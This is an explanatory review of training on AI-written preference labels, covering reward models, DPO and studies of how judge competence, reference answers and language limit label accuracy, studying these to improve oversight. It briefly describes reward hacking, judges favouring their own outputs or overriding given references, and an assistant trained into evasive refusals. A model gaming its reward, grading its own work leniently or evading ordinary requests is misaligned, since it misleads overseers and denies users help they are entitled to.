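# AI preference labels from annotators that lack competence, and how annotator skill limits the reward model

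## How AI-labelled preferences become a reward model

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. The annotator is a person in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and another language model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A labelling model is faster and costs much less than a person, but it may be too weak in the subject or the language to tell which answer is better, and its label still goes into the training data.

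*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that includes a lease accounting question written by financial professionals. On 1 April 2023 a business leases telephones for its sales staff for two years. It pays $3,000 at once, $9,000 at the end of March 2024 and $9,000 at the end of March 2025. The task is to work out what its accounts for the year to 31 December 2023 should show under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard on leases. Telephones count as low-value assets, so the business can spread the rent evenly over the lease. The rent totals $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875. The business has paid only $3,000 by then, so it records the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense.

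Suppose a model has to choose between two answers. Answer A gives the working above. Answer B is longer and tidier, but it charges $3,000 to the year because that is how much cash was paid out. A model that cannot solve the problem still has to choose, and it may pick B. Unless somebody checks, nothing marks that choice as a guess, and the dataset records B as preferred and A as rejected for that prompt.

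### Where the practice came from

RLAIF dates from *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic without any human labels for harmfulness. A language model compared pairs of answers to hostile prompts, judging each pair by one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and produced 182,831 comparisons. The team still used 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. They had also tested models as judges on 221 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the team wrote 217 harder comparisons. They stated that AI supervision can scale up only if the supervisor's capability keeps pace with that of the model it supervises.

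Two years later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) dropped the human labels altogether. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they trained models on AI labels for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. On the first two, human evaluators liked the results about as much as those from training on human labels. On the third, they rated 88% of the AI-trained model's replies harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. The team estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. The results are encouraging, but none of the three tasks looks much like the lease question; most literate people can tell whether a summary of a Reddit post is good, for example.

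Some hard questions need no annotator because a program can check the answer, as with code that must run or mathematics with a known result. Developers can then reward the policy based on whether the answer passes the check. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) covers this approach. Annotators still have to judge answers that no program can check, including answers to the lease question until somebody writes out the solution.

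### From a prompt to a stored label

The process starts with a set of prompts. The model in training (the policy), or an earlier version of it, writes two answers to each prompt. Developers sample these answers with some randomness so that they differ.

The AI annotator, the language model that supplies the verdicts, then receives a judging prompt. In Lee and colleagues' version, the prompt contains an introduction to the task, sometimes a few worked examples, the source text, both answers, and a stub such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers read off the probabilities that the annotator assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale the two to sum to one. In a variant, the annotator first writes out its reasoning, which is added to the prompt before the stub.

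The order of the answers can sway the verdict, so the researchers ask twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. The largest of their three annotators from Google's PaLM 2 family chose the same position both times in 18% of cases. The smallest did so in 56%, and in nearly all of those it chose the second answer. Averaging pulls such verdicts towards an even split. Other teams treat an inconsistent pair as a tie, as Krumdick and colleagues do, or discard it. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a small experiment in making a model's prose sound more like speech, kept 307 of 382 pairs after discarding the inconsistent ones. All these methods deal with verdicts that depend on position, but they don't help when an annotator picks the $3,000 answer in both orders because it confuses cash paid with expense incurred.

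Each entry in the dataset is a preference pair, made up of the prompt, the two answers, and a label. A hard label records only which answer won, while a soft label keeps the annotator's probabilities. If the annotator gives answer B 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in the other, the soft label is the average, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected that this was because the annotator's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an answer given 0.7 was the right choice about 70% of the time. Having the annotator write out its reasoning first spoiled this calibration by pushing the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1, so the team eventually limited them to between 40% and 60%.

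### From stored labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Once trained on the preference pairs, it can score answers that no annotator has seen. It can be much smaller than the annotator. Lee and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on preference labels from the largest, and they describe this as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

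The scores have no natural unit. What ties them to the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

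Training adjusts the reward model until the stored labels look probable. For each pair with a hard label, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently has the lease question right, and scores A at 1 and B at 0. Then:

Label "A is better": loss = −log σ(1 − 0) = −log 0.73 = 0.31
Label "B is better": loss = −log σ(0 − 1) = −log 0.27 = 1.31

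A label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite verdict, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the mistaken one. The mistaken label therefore shifts the scores nearly three times as much here, because the reward model already favored the correct verdict. The formula doesn't account for whether the annotator understood the question.

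When a soft label puts 0.7 on B, the loss is 0.7 times the second line plus 0.3 times the first. If this pair were the only data, training would settle with B ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. A hard label for B sets no such limit, because the loss keeps falling as B's lead grows.

The last step trains the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Lee and colleagues maximise

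(1 − β) × reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. With β set to 0.05, the reward dominates, and the KL term discourages the policy from moving too far from that model. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better answers.

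### Three ways to use the annotator

In the original pipeline, described above, the annotator finishes its work before the policy's training begins. A wrong verdict is one of thousands in a fixed dataset, and other pairs may outweigh it. If they agree with it instead, the reward model generalises. From B's win over A, it can learn that expense equals cash paid, or just that longer and tidier answers are better, since the label fits both. One practical advantage of this pipeline is that developers can test the reward model against gold labels (verdicts from experts or answer keys that they treat as correct) before any policy trains on its scores. It also has a weakness that no annotator can fix, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. The reward model learned from answers that the policy wrote at the start, and as the policy changes, its answers become less and less like those.

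Direct preference optimisation (DPO) cuts out the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. *FairJudge* (2026), which applies the method to training a judge, gives a loss that can be written like this:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it, and β sets how strongly the policy is held to that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β × log(π/π₀) standing where the score used to stand. A wrong verdict on the lease question therefore makes the policy itself more likely to write answer B relative to answer A. If training starts from the reference copy, the bracket is zero for every pair and the policy gives each label even odds, so right and wrong labels begin with the same weight. There is no separate scorer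 to test along the way. In small datasets each label also counts for a lot. The first round of *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* used 89 pairs and went over them more than three times, so one bad label was over 1% of everything the policy learned from. The round went well, for what it is worth: the tuned model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons and lost two. But the target was a matter of style, and nobody needed to know any accounting.

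The annotator can also score answers directly during reinforcement learning, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF. They prompt the annotator to rate each new answer from 1 to 10, then average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the annotator assigns to each. If it puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the score is 7.4, which they then rescale to between −1 and 1. This avoids staleness, because the annotator always scores the policy's current answers. In their summarisation test, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, with an annotator of the same size in both cases.

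A wrong verdict has a different effect in live scoring, though, because there is no dataset in which other labels could outweigh it. The policy receives the reward immediately, and again whenever it writes another answer of the same kind. If the annotator gives high marks to accounts that confuse cash with expense, the policy will learn this by trial and error.

### What counts as competence

An annotator's competence is how often its verdicts are correct on a given kind of task. It varies with the subject, language and difficulty, so no single figure describes a model. Lee and colleagues found that their largest annotator, with the best prompt for each task, agreed with human labels on 78% of summaries, 72% of harmlessness comparisons and 69% of helpfulness comparisons. The summary figure is presumably inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly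 confident, and all three figures measure agreement with people, which is only a proxy for correctness. Random guessing between two answers scores 50%. If an annotator scores well below that, something in the answers is leading it to the wrong choice.

The idea of competence also assumes that a correct verdict exists. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who give evidence about a fact from those who speak for a population or have some authority to decide how a system should behave. Judging facts requires expertise, but it makes much less sense to ask whether someone is competent to say which of two greetings they like.

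An annotator's errors are random if the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the content of the answers. For example, an annotator that knows nothing about leases and in effect tosses a coin makes random errors. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the prompt or the answer, such as topic, language, length or fluency. An annotator that always chooses the answer in which expense equals cash paid makes systematic errors, and a reward model can learn the rule behind them. The same habit can cause either kind of error. A preference for whichever answer comes second causes random errors as long as developers shuffle the order, but it becomes a preference for one model if that model's answers always come second.

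If a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the bias cancels when it compares two of them, but an uneven bias does not. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, reports that its judge consistently overrates models' work compared with human experts, even with a detailed rubric. It also gives an example of uneven bias, excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6 from one analysis because that model, acting as the judge, showed a significant bias when evaluating its own work.

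Human annotators have these problems too. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that human annotators of their summarisation data agreed with one another only 73% to 77% of the time. Krumdick and colleagues had three experts, who could see the correct solution, grade each of 1,200 answers. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of them. Much of the rest involved a single dissent or a "not sure", and the team discarded 14% as ambiguous. People also make systematic errors. In Anthropic's work before *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the assistant became evasive as a result.

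Coyne notes that developers usually check human annotators against gold labels or against each other. Comparing annotators with each other works only if they do not share the same misconceptions. A crowd may meet this condition, since different people have different gaps in their knowledge. When one model labels the whole dataset, it will tend to repeat any misconception about leases on every lease question.

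## Why a judge that cannot answer a question often misjudges the answers

Developers who let a model label answers it could not have written assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is often true. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but it can check two proposed factors in a moment by multiplying them. If judging answers were always this much easier, a weak annotator could label a much stronger policy's answers reasonably well.

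In both examples the answer contains everything a checker needs. The same is roughly true of a summary when the judge has the source text, which may partly explain why AI labels worked so well on Reddit posts. The lease question is harder to judge. A judge can check the sums in answer A without knowing any accounting, but the sums in answer B are also correct. Answer B is wrong because it treats the cash paid as the expense, and a judge needs the same knowledge to catch this mistake as to answer the question.

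When checking an answer is far easier than producing one, a program can often do the checking, and developers have little need for an annotator. Annotators therefore get many questions like the one about the lease.

Still, a judge has some advantages over a solver. It sees two worked answers, and if they disagree, at least one must be wrong. It can compare the working to find the step where they diverge. It also only has to rank the answers. How much these advantages help is an empirical question.

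### Judging with and without the answer

Krumdick and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their finance professionals wrote 160 questions, including the one about the lease, and spent about an hour on each question and its solution. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chat models. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these 40 questions, and the team corrected 15 that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and the experts graded the 1,200 responses.

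Five of the six also served as judges. Each judge had already taken the test, so the researchers could separate the questions it had answered correctly from those it had not. In the main task, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer, wrote out its reasoning, and then chose which answer was correct. The researchers took the majority verdict of five runs. The judge had no reference answer in one condition, its own answer in another, and the expert's answer in a third.

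The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. If the judge and the experts each choose the first answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. A judge that agrees with the experts on 93% of pairs then has a kappa of (0.93 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.86, and one that agrees on 58% has a kappa of 0.16. These conversions are approximate for this experiment because the judge's verdict counted as a tie if it changed when the order of the answers changed.

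| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | κ, no reference | κ, own answer | κ, expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
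| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | No | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o scores 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. We would expect this gap if the judge simply compares both answers with its own, since that helps when its own answer is right and misleads it when that answer is wrong. GPT-4o was also one of the candidates, so the wrong answer in some of these pairs was presumably its own.

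GPT-4o misjudged answers to the questions it had failed mostly because it didn't know which result was right. When it was given the expert's solution, its score on those same questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 (last column), so it could read the answers and tell them apart well enough. Those questions may also be harder, which could make wrong answers to them harder for anyone to spot, but the improvement answers most of that objection.

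The table gives some support to the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B judged better than chance on questions they had failed, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.39, or very roughly 65% and 70% agreement. But these figures probably overstate how well the models would judge in RLAIF, where both answers usually come from the same policy. Here each pair came from two different models, sometimes of very different quality, which Krumdick and colleagues note can make the choice fairly easy.

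A reference answer can also make up for much of a judge's lack of ability. Qwen 2.5 7B with the expert's answer could judge the same set of responses better than GPT-4o without it. GPT-4o was a far stronger model and had answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 46%.

The expert references helped mostly because they were correct. The team compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, and 0.46 with no reference. A reference from an unrelated question made little difference, at 0.50. But when people edited the expert's solution so that it looked the same but reached a wrong result, kappa fell to 0.21, so a plausible wrong reference did far more harm than an irrelevant one.

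The researchers also had the judges grade single answers as correct or incorrect. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the rest. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than wrong answers they had not written. This gap was widest when the judge had no reference or used one it had written itself, and an expert reference narrowed it.

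Kappa does not separate random errors from systematic ones, which is a pity, because a reward model can learn the systematic ones.

### How closely judging follows answering

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined the same relationship and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It tested 11 judges on answers from three mostly weaker models, using 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. The judges saw one answer at a time and labeled it correct or incorrect.

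Their results at first look like those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. F1 falls when a judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

But F1 depends heavily on the share of answers that are right. A judge that accepts every answer gets an F1 of 89% where 80% of the answers are right, and 33% where 20% are right. Candidates tend to do better on the questions that the judge can answer, so a gap like Llama's could in principle arise without any skill at judging. The judges did lean towards acceptance. Averaged over the datasets, the share of answers they labelled correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the true share.

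The team therefore measured the link question by question, holding the candidate's correctness fixed. For each question they recorded whether the judge answered it correctly (G), whether it judged the candidate's answer correctly (J), and whether that answer was right (A). They then computed a partial correlation:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

The partial correlation between answering and judging measures how closely the two are related after removing the linear effect of A. Across 11 judges and three main datasets, it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

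That seems too strong. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations range from 0.13 to 0.29. If a judge answers half the questions correctly and also judges half of them correctly, a correlation of 0.28 means that it judges correctly 64% of the time on questions it can answer and 36% of the time on those it can't. Most people choosing an annotator would want to know about a gap that size. The figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, deserve less weight because some judges got so few problems wrong that there was little to compare.

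The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the pairs that Krumdick and colleagues used, one answer was always right and the other wrong, so a judge gained nothing by being generous. The gap between questions it could and couldn't answer was still large, so generosity can't fully explain it. The studies also agree that knowing the answer is not enough. On MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when the candidate's answer was wrong. Persuasive working can apparently lead a judge to reject a result it would have reached alone.

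Lin and colleagues found that using the judge's own answer as a reference raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average and pushed it above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. They present this as an advantage because a developer can then choose a judge by testing how well it answers questions. However, the judge's mistakes in answering also carry over into its verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

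The studies differ in how strong a link they find, and the questions they use may explain much of this. In a multiple-choice test, a model can pick the right option by luck, which blurs the line between questions it can and can't answer. Guessing right is much harder on a multi-step finance question when the experts mark the whole response wrong for any error. So the results from Krumdick and colleagues are probably the better guide to questions like the one about the lease, and those from Lin and colleagues are a useful warning against treating a model's exam results as a measure of how well it judges.

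### What a judge uses when it lacks the knowledge

Random errors in preference labels are relatively harmless. But when a language model that knows nothing about leases compares two answers about them, its errors aren't random, because its choice still depends on other differences between the answers.

One such feature is position, which the smallest PaLM 2 annotator relied on far more than the largest, perhaps because a model falls back on position when it is unsure. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, but not a bias toward length, formatting or confidence, because those stay with the answer. Earlier research has found that judges favour longer answers, well-formatted answers, and answers that don't express uncertainty. Answer B, which is long and tidy, would benefit from all three preferences.

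In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, an early study of judges on mathematics, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how well surface features of solutions predict a judge's verdicts. They gave judges two solutions to a problem and asked whether both were right, neither was, or only one was, and if so which. They then trained simple classifiers that didn't understand the mathematics to predict the verdicts. One kind used only which words appeared in the solutions, and another used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. Both predicted roughly 70% to 75% of the verdicts of four large judges.

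This result shows that a reward model could imitate much of such a judge's behaviour without learning any mathematics. It does not prove that style determined 70% of verdicts. The four verdicts were not equally common, so a classifier could beat 25% just by learning which was most common. Correct solutions may also be worded differently from incorrect ones, which would make even a judge that followed every step somewhat predictable. And the models are from 2024 or earlier.

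The same study looked at problems where one model was right and the other wrong. When the generally stronger model was right, the judges usually picked its answer, in some cases almost every time. When the weaker model was right, their accuracy was often below 20%. The judges didn't know which model had written which solution. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly, and that this misleads the judges.

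Another possible explanation is that when a strong candidate gets a problem wrong, the judge would often make the same mistake. The judge would then prefer the wrong answer because it matches its own. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true. A reward model could learn a style in the first case and a misconception in the second.

Judges were much better at comparing models than at comparing answers. The large judges consistently identified which of two models was better overall. But even with the best judge, taking whichever answer it preferred improved on the better of the two models by less than one percentage point on average. Having the judge solve the problem too, and taking a majority vote of the three answers, worked at least as well. This is a problem for preference labelling when the same policy writes both answers, because there is no better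 model to identify and the annotator has to compare the answers, which these judges did poorly.

The judges were also worst at recognising when both solutions were wrong, whereas the best judges recognised over 95% of the cases in which both were right. People might expect the opposite, since a single bad step is enough to make a solution wrong. Stephan and colleagues mention research on the "Generative AI Paradox", the finding that language models can be better at producing a solution than at analysing one. If so, developers should be careful about assuming that checking an answer is easier than producing it, as it is in sudoku.

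### When the judge overrides the reference

Since a correct reference answer corrects so many verdicts, it matters whether a judge will use one that contradicts what it has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. The researchers replaced the reference answer with a different one and told the judge to grade against the reference it was given, so an answer that matched the new reference should count as correct.

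In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer has been changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor. A candidate answers "Bing Russell". The judge writes in its reasoning that the reference is incorrect, gives Shere Khan as the right answer, and marks the candidate wrong.

On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% when the researchers replaced them with random answers of the same type. It accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the replacement reference. More plausible replacements caused smaller drops, of 8 to 22 points across the four datasets. Larger models were not reliably better, and Qwen 2.5 32B did worse than the 7B version in some tests.

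The researchers trace this to parametric knowledge, the associations stored in a model's weights during training. The stronger the association, the more often the judge follows it instead of the reference in its prompt. Judges overrode the reference more often on settled scientific facts than on facts that change quickly, and more often when the replacement was a famous person. On the science questions with random replacements, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened the drop from 49 points to 66, apparently because the reasoning gave it a chance to recall stored associations. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference narrowed the drop to 34 points.

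Much of this behavior is hard to fault, because the swapped references were false and a person asked to mark "Bing Russell" correct might also object. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges override a deliberately wrong reference and so grade an answer correctly. Developers have to worry about the reverse case, in which the reference is right and the judge's own answer is wrong. A judge has no independent way to tell the two cases apart, because in both the reference conflicts with one of its strong associations.

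Some evidence suggests that the reverse case is less common than these numbers imply. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also picked out questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference. The judge graded once with that reference and once with its own answer as the reference, and its accuracy was nearly the same both times. The judges therefore seem to have followed a reference that contradicted them about as well as one that agreed with them. Some of the disagreements were slight, though. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, for example, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o had answered "secularism".

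The finance results show the same pattern. When given the expert's answer, Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.92 on questions it had failed, about the same as on questions it had got right. Phi-4's kappa fell more, from 0.91 on questions it had got right to 0.75 on those it had failed. One plausible reason is that a model that gets a question wrong is often guessing, and a model is easily corrected when it is guessing. On this view, a judge that doesn't know how to account for leases will follow the accountant's solution, while one that has firmly learned that expense equals cash paid may mark it down. The second kind of judge is more dangerous as an annotator, and a reference helps it less.

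Newer models seem to follow references much better. GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test of random or plausible replacements. A version of Qwen 3 30B trained to reason at length lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

### Expert work

In all of these experiments an answer is right or wrong, and a good reference settles most cases, but professional work is often less clear-cut. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a ruling on a set of facts. The real examining committee marked the rulings, and so did GPT-4o, using the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

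The committee gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The pass mark was 50. GPT-4o gave the three models 88, 90 and 85. The biggest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, worth up to 30 points. The committee gave all three models zero because it found that they had misapplied provisions, cited some that don't exist, or merely repeated those already in the case description. GPT-4o gave each of them 28.

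The two sets of marks were much closer on language, at least for the two stronger models. The rulings looked professional. At first they seemed legally valid even to the committee, which found the problems only on closer reading.

This test was small, with three scripts and one judge, and the exam was in Polish, which may have made the judge's task harder. But it complements the finance results because here the judge did have a correct analysis to work from. Comparing a ruling of several pages with a model analysis takes expertise that comparing $7,875 with $3,000 does not, because the marker has to recognise which departures matter and whether each article supports the point it is cited for.

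The damage to preference labels would depend on which rulings a developer compared. GPT-4o added 51 points to the best ruling and 77 to the worst, so a 29-point difference in quality shrank to three. If it had overrated every ruling equally, the bias would have cancelled out. Its scores would still have ranked Claude's and GPT-4.1's rulings above Bielik's, but only narrowly, and would have ranked Claude's above GPT-4.1's, against the committee's view.

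GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models can answer many of the questions it could not, so the problem now arises on harder work. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading them as it would grade a person. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both, along with four other models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

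Those results measure how well the models do the work, not how well they would judge it. But where the two abilities are correlated, as they were on the finance questions, the same gaps would appear in the models' judgments. A model that doesn't know what makes a research plan good is likely to leave it out of its own plan, and then not notice the omission when comparing that plan with a better one.

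## Judging in languages the annotator handles poorly

Suppose the lease question and both answers are in Swahili. A judge that knows the accounting can still fail. It may misread the text, for instance by confusing rent owed with rent paid. It may read the text well but lack local knowledge, which would matter if the question were about Kenyan tax instead of an international standard. Or it may understand everything but mark Swahili answers more leniently than the same answers in English.

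If a judge is equally lenient towards all Swahili answers, its leniency doesn't change which of two Swahili answers it prefers. The leniency matters only when developers compare scores across languages or hold single answers to a fixed pass mark. A judge that misreads Swahili, however, will often pick the wrong answer.

### Telling the failures apart

The usual test is to give a judge the same question and answer in several languages. If it judges correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili, it probably had the knowledge it needed but either misunderstood the Swahili or applied different standards to it. A comprehension test, with simple Swahili questions about a Swahili passage that contains the answers, can help distinguish the two. If the judge passes but its verdicts still change with the language, it is probably applying different standards.

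Parallel translations don't reveal whether a judge lacks local knowledge. A judge with no knowledge of Kenyan tax may make the same mistake in both languages and so appear consistent. To catch such mistakes, developers need labels from people who know both the place and the language.

A judge's consistency across languages is weak evidence that its verdicts are correct. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured consistency and correctness on six datasets. The judge was most consistent on a set of exam questions, where it was right only 56% of the time. On a set about how stories end, it was right 74% of the time but far less consistent.

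A poor translation of the test can also lower a judge's measured accuracy. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, one judge's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1% when a weaker model translated the test. The ranking of the judges stayed the same, so such tests can still show which judge is better even when they understate the judges' accuracy.

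### The same answers in many languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges parallel material from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. The average kappa was about 0.3.

Kappa is this low partly because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when a judge accepts almost everything. Every answer in the study was correct, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them. Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use, accepted 96.9% of the answers to a set of reading questions, with a kappa of 0.30. At that acceptance rate, verdicts in two languages would match about 94% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.30 means they actually matched about 96% of the time. The problem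 is more serious in mathematics, where GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct solutions with a kappa of 0.24, or about 80% agreement.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. On the reading questions, verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with the English ones at kappas of 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics in Telugu, Llama 3.3 70B's kappa with its English verdicts was 0.002, no better than chance. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and Aya Expanse agreed least with its English verdicts despite its multilingual training.

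Because Fu and Liu used only correct answers, a judge that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human annotations generally supported the changes.

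Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, tested for both kinds of error. For each of 311 exam questions in 23 languages, they showed each judge the right option and one wrong option separately. The judges were GPT-6.1, the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, and Jev, a cheap model that outputs probabilities instead of text. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

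| Language | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.3% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| German | 96.1% | 92.8% | 87.8% |
| Hindi | 96.1% | 88.6% | 77.8% |
| Albanian | 96.6% | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Welsh | 96.8% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Swahili | 95.2% | 83.1% | 76.2% |
| Odia | 95.7% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| Burmese | 94.9% | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Yoruba | 93.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |

GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time on average, so a leading model has almost no problem with other languages on questions like these. Cheaper models still have the problem, and their price makes them tempting for labelling in bulk. GPT-6.1 cost 32 times as much as Jev on this test.

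The table also shows that the amount of data available in a language is only a rough guide to how well a judge performs in it. The benchmark classes Hindi as high-resource (plenty of data exists for it) and Albanian as low-resource, but both cheaper judges did better in Albanian than in Hindi.

Jev mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. In low-resource languages, 8.25% of its verdicts accepted an answer that it had correctly rejected in English, compared with 1.88% in high-resource languages. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of right answers. So developers can't assume that a judge will be too lenient in a language it handles poorly, or use the same adjustment to correct every judge.

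Jev's probabilities help show whether it confuses right and wrong answers or only applies a different threshold for accepting them. Liu and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the chance that the judge gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Unlike balanced accuracy, it doesn't depend on the threshold. In Tajik, Jev's AUROC was 96.0%, close to its 97.8% in English, but its balanced accuracy was 6.5 points lower than in English. Most of that loss therefore probably came from a misplaced threshold. In Yoruba, the AUROC fell to 86.6%, which moving the threshold can't fix. When the judge compares two answers, much of the Tajik error should cancel out, but the Yoruba error would remain.

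In *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge comparing pairs of answers was right 83.5% of the time in Hindi but only 66% in Swahili. When the researchers swapped the order of the Swahili answers, the judge kept its choice only 48% of the time. If the choices that changed were right half the time, those that held were right about 83% of the time. A developer who discarded the inconsistent pairs would then have much better labels, but would lose more than half of the Swahili data. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), another multilingual test of judges, 23% to 26% of the expected verdicts in Yoruba were invalid across the three prompts tested.

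### Local knowledge and native speakers

Exam questions translated into 23 languages are a poor test of whether a judge knows what speakers of those languages want. *MENLO* (2025) provides human ratings of qualities such as cultural relevance for responses in 47 language varieties. Liu and colleagues built preference pairs from these ratings and checked how often each judge chose the higher-rated response.

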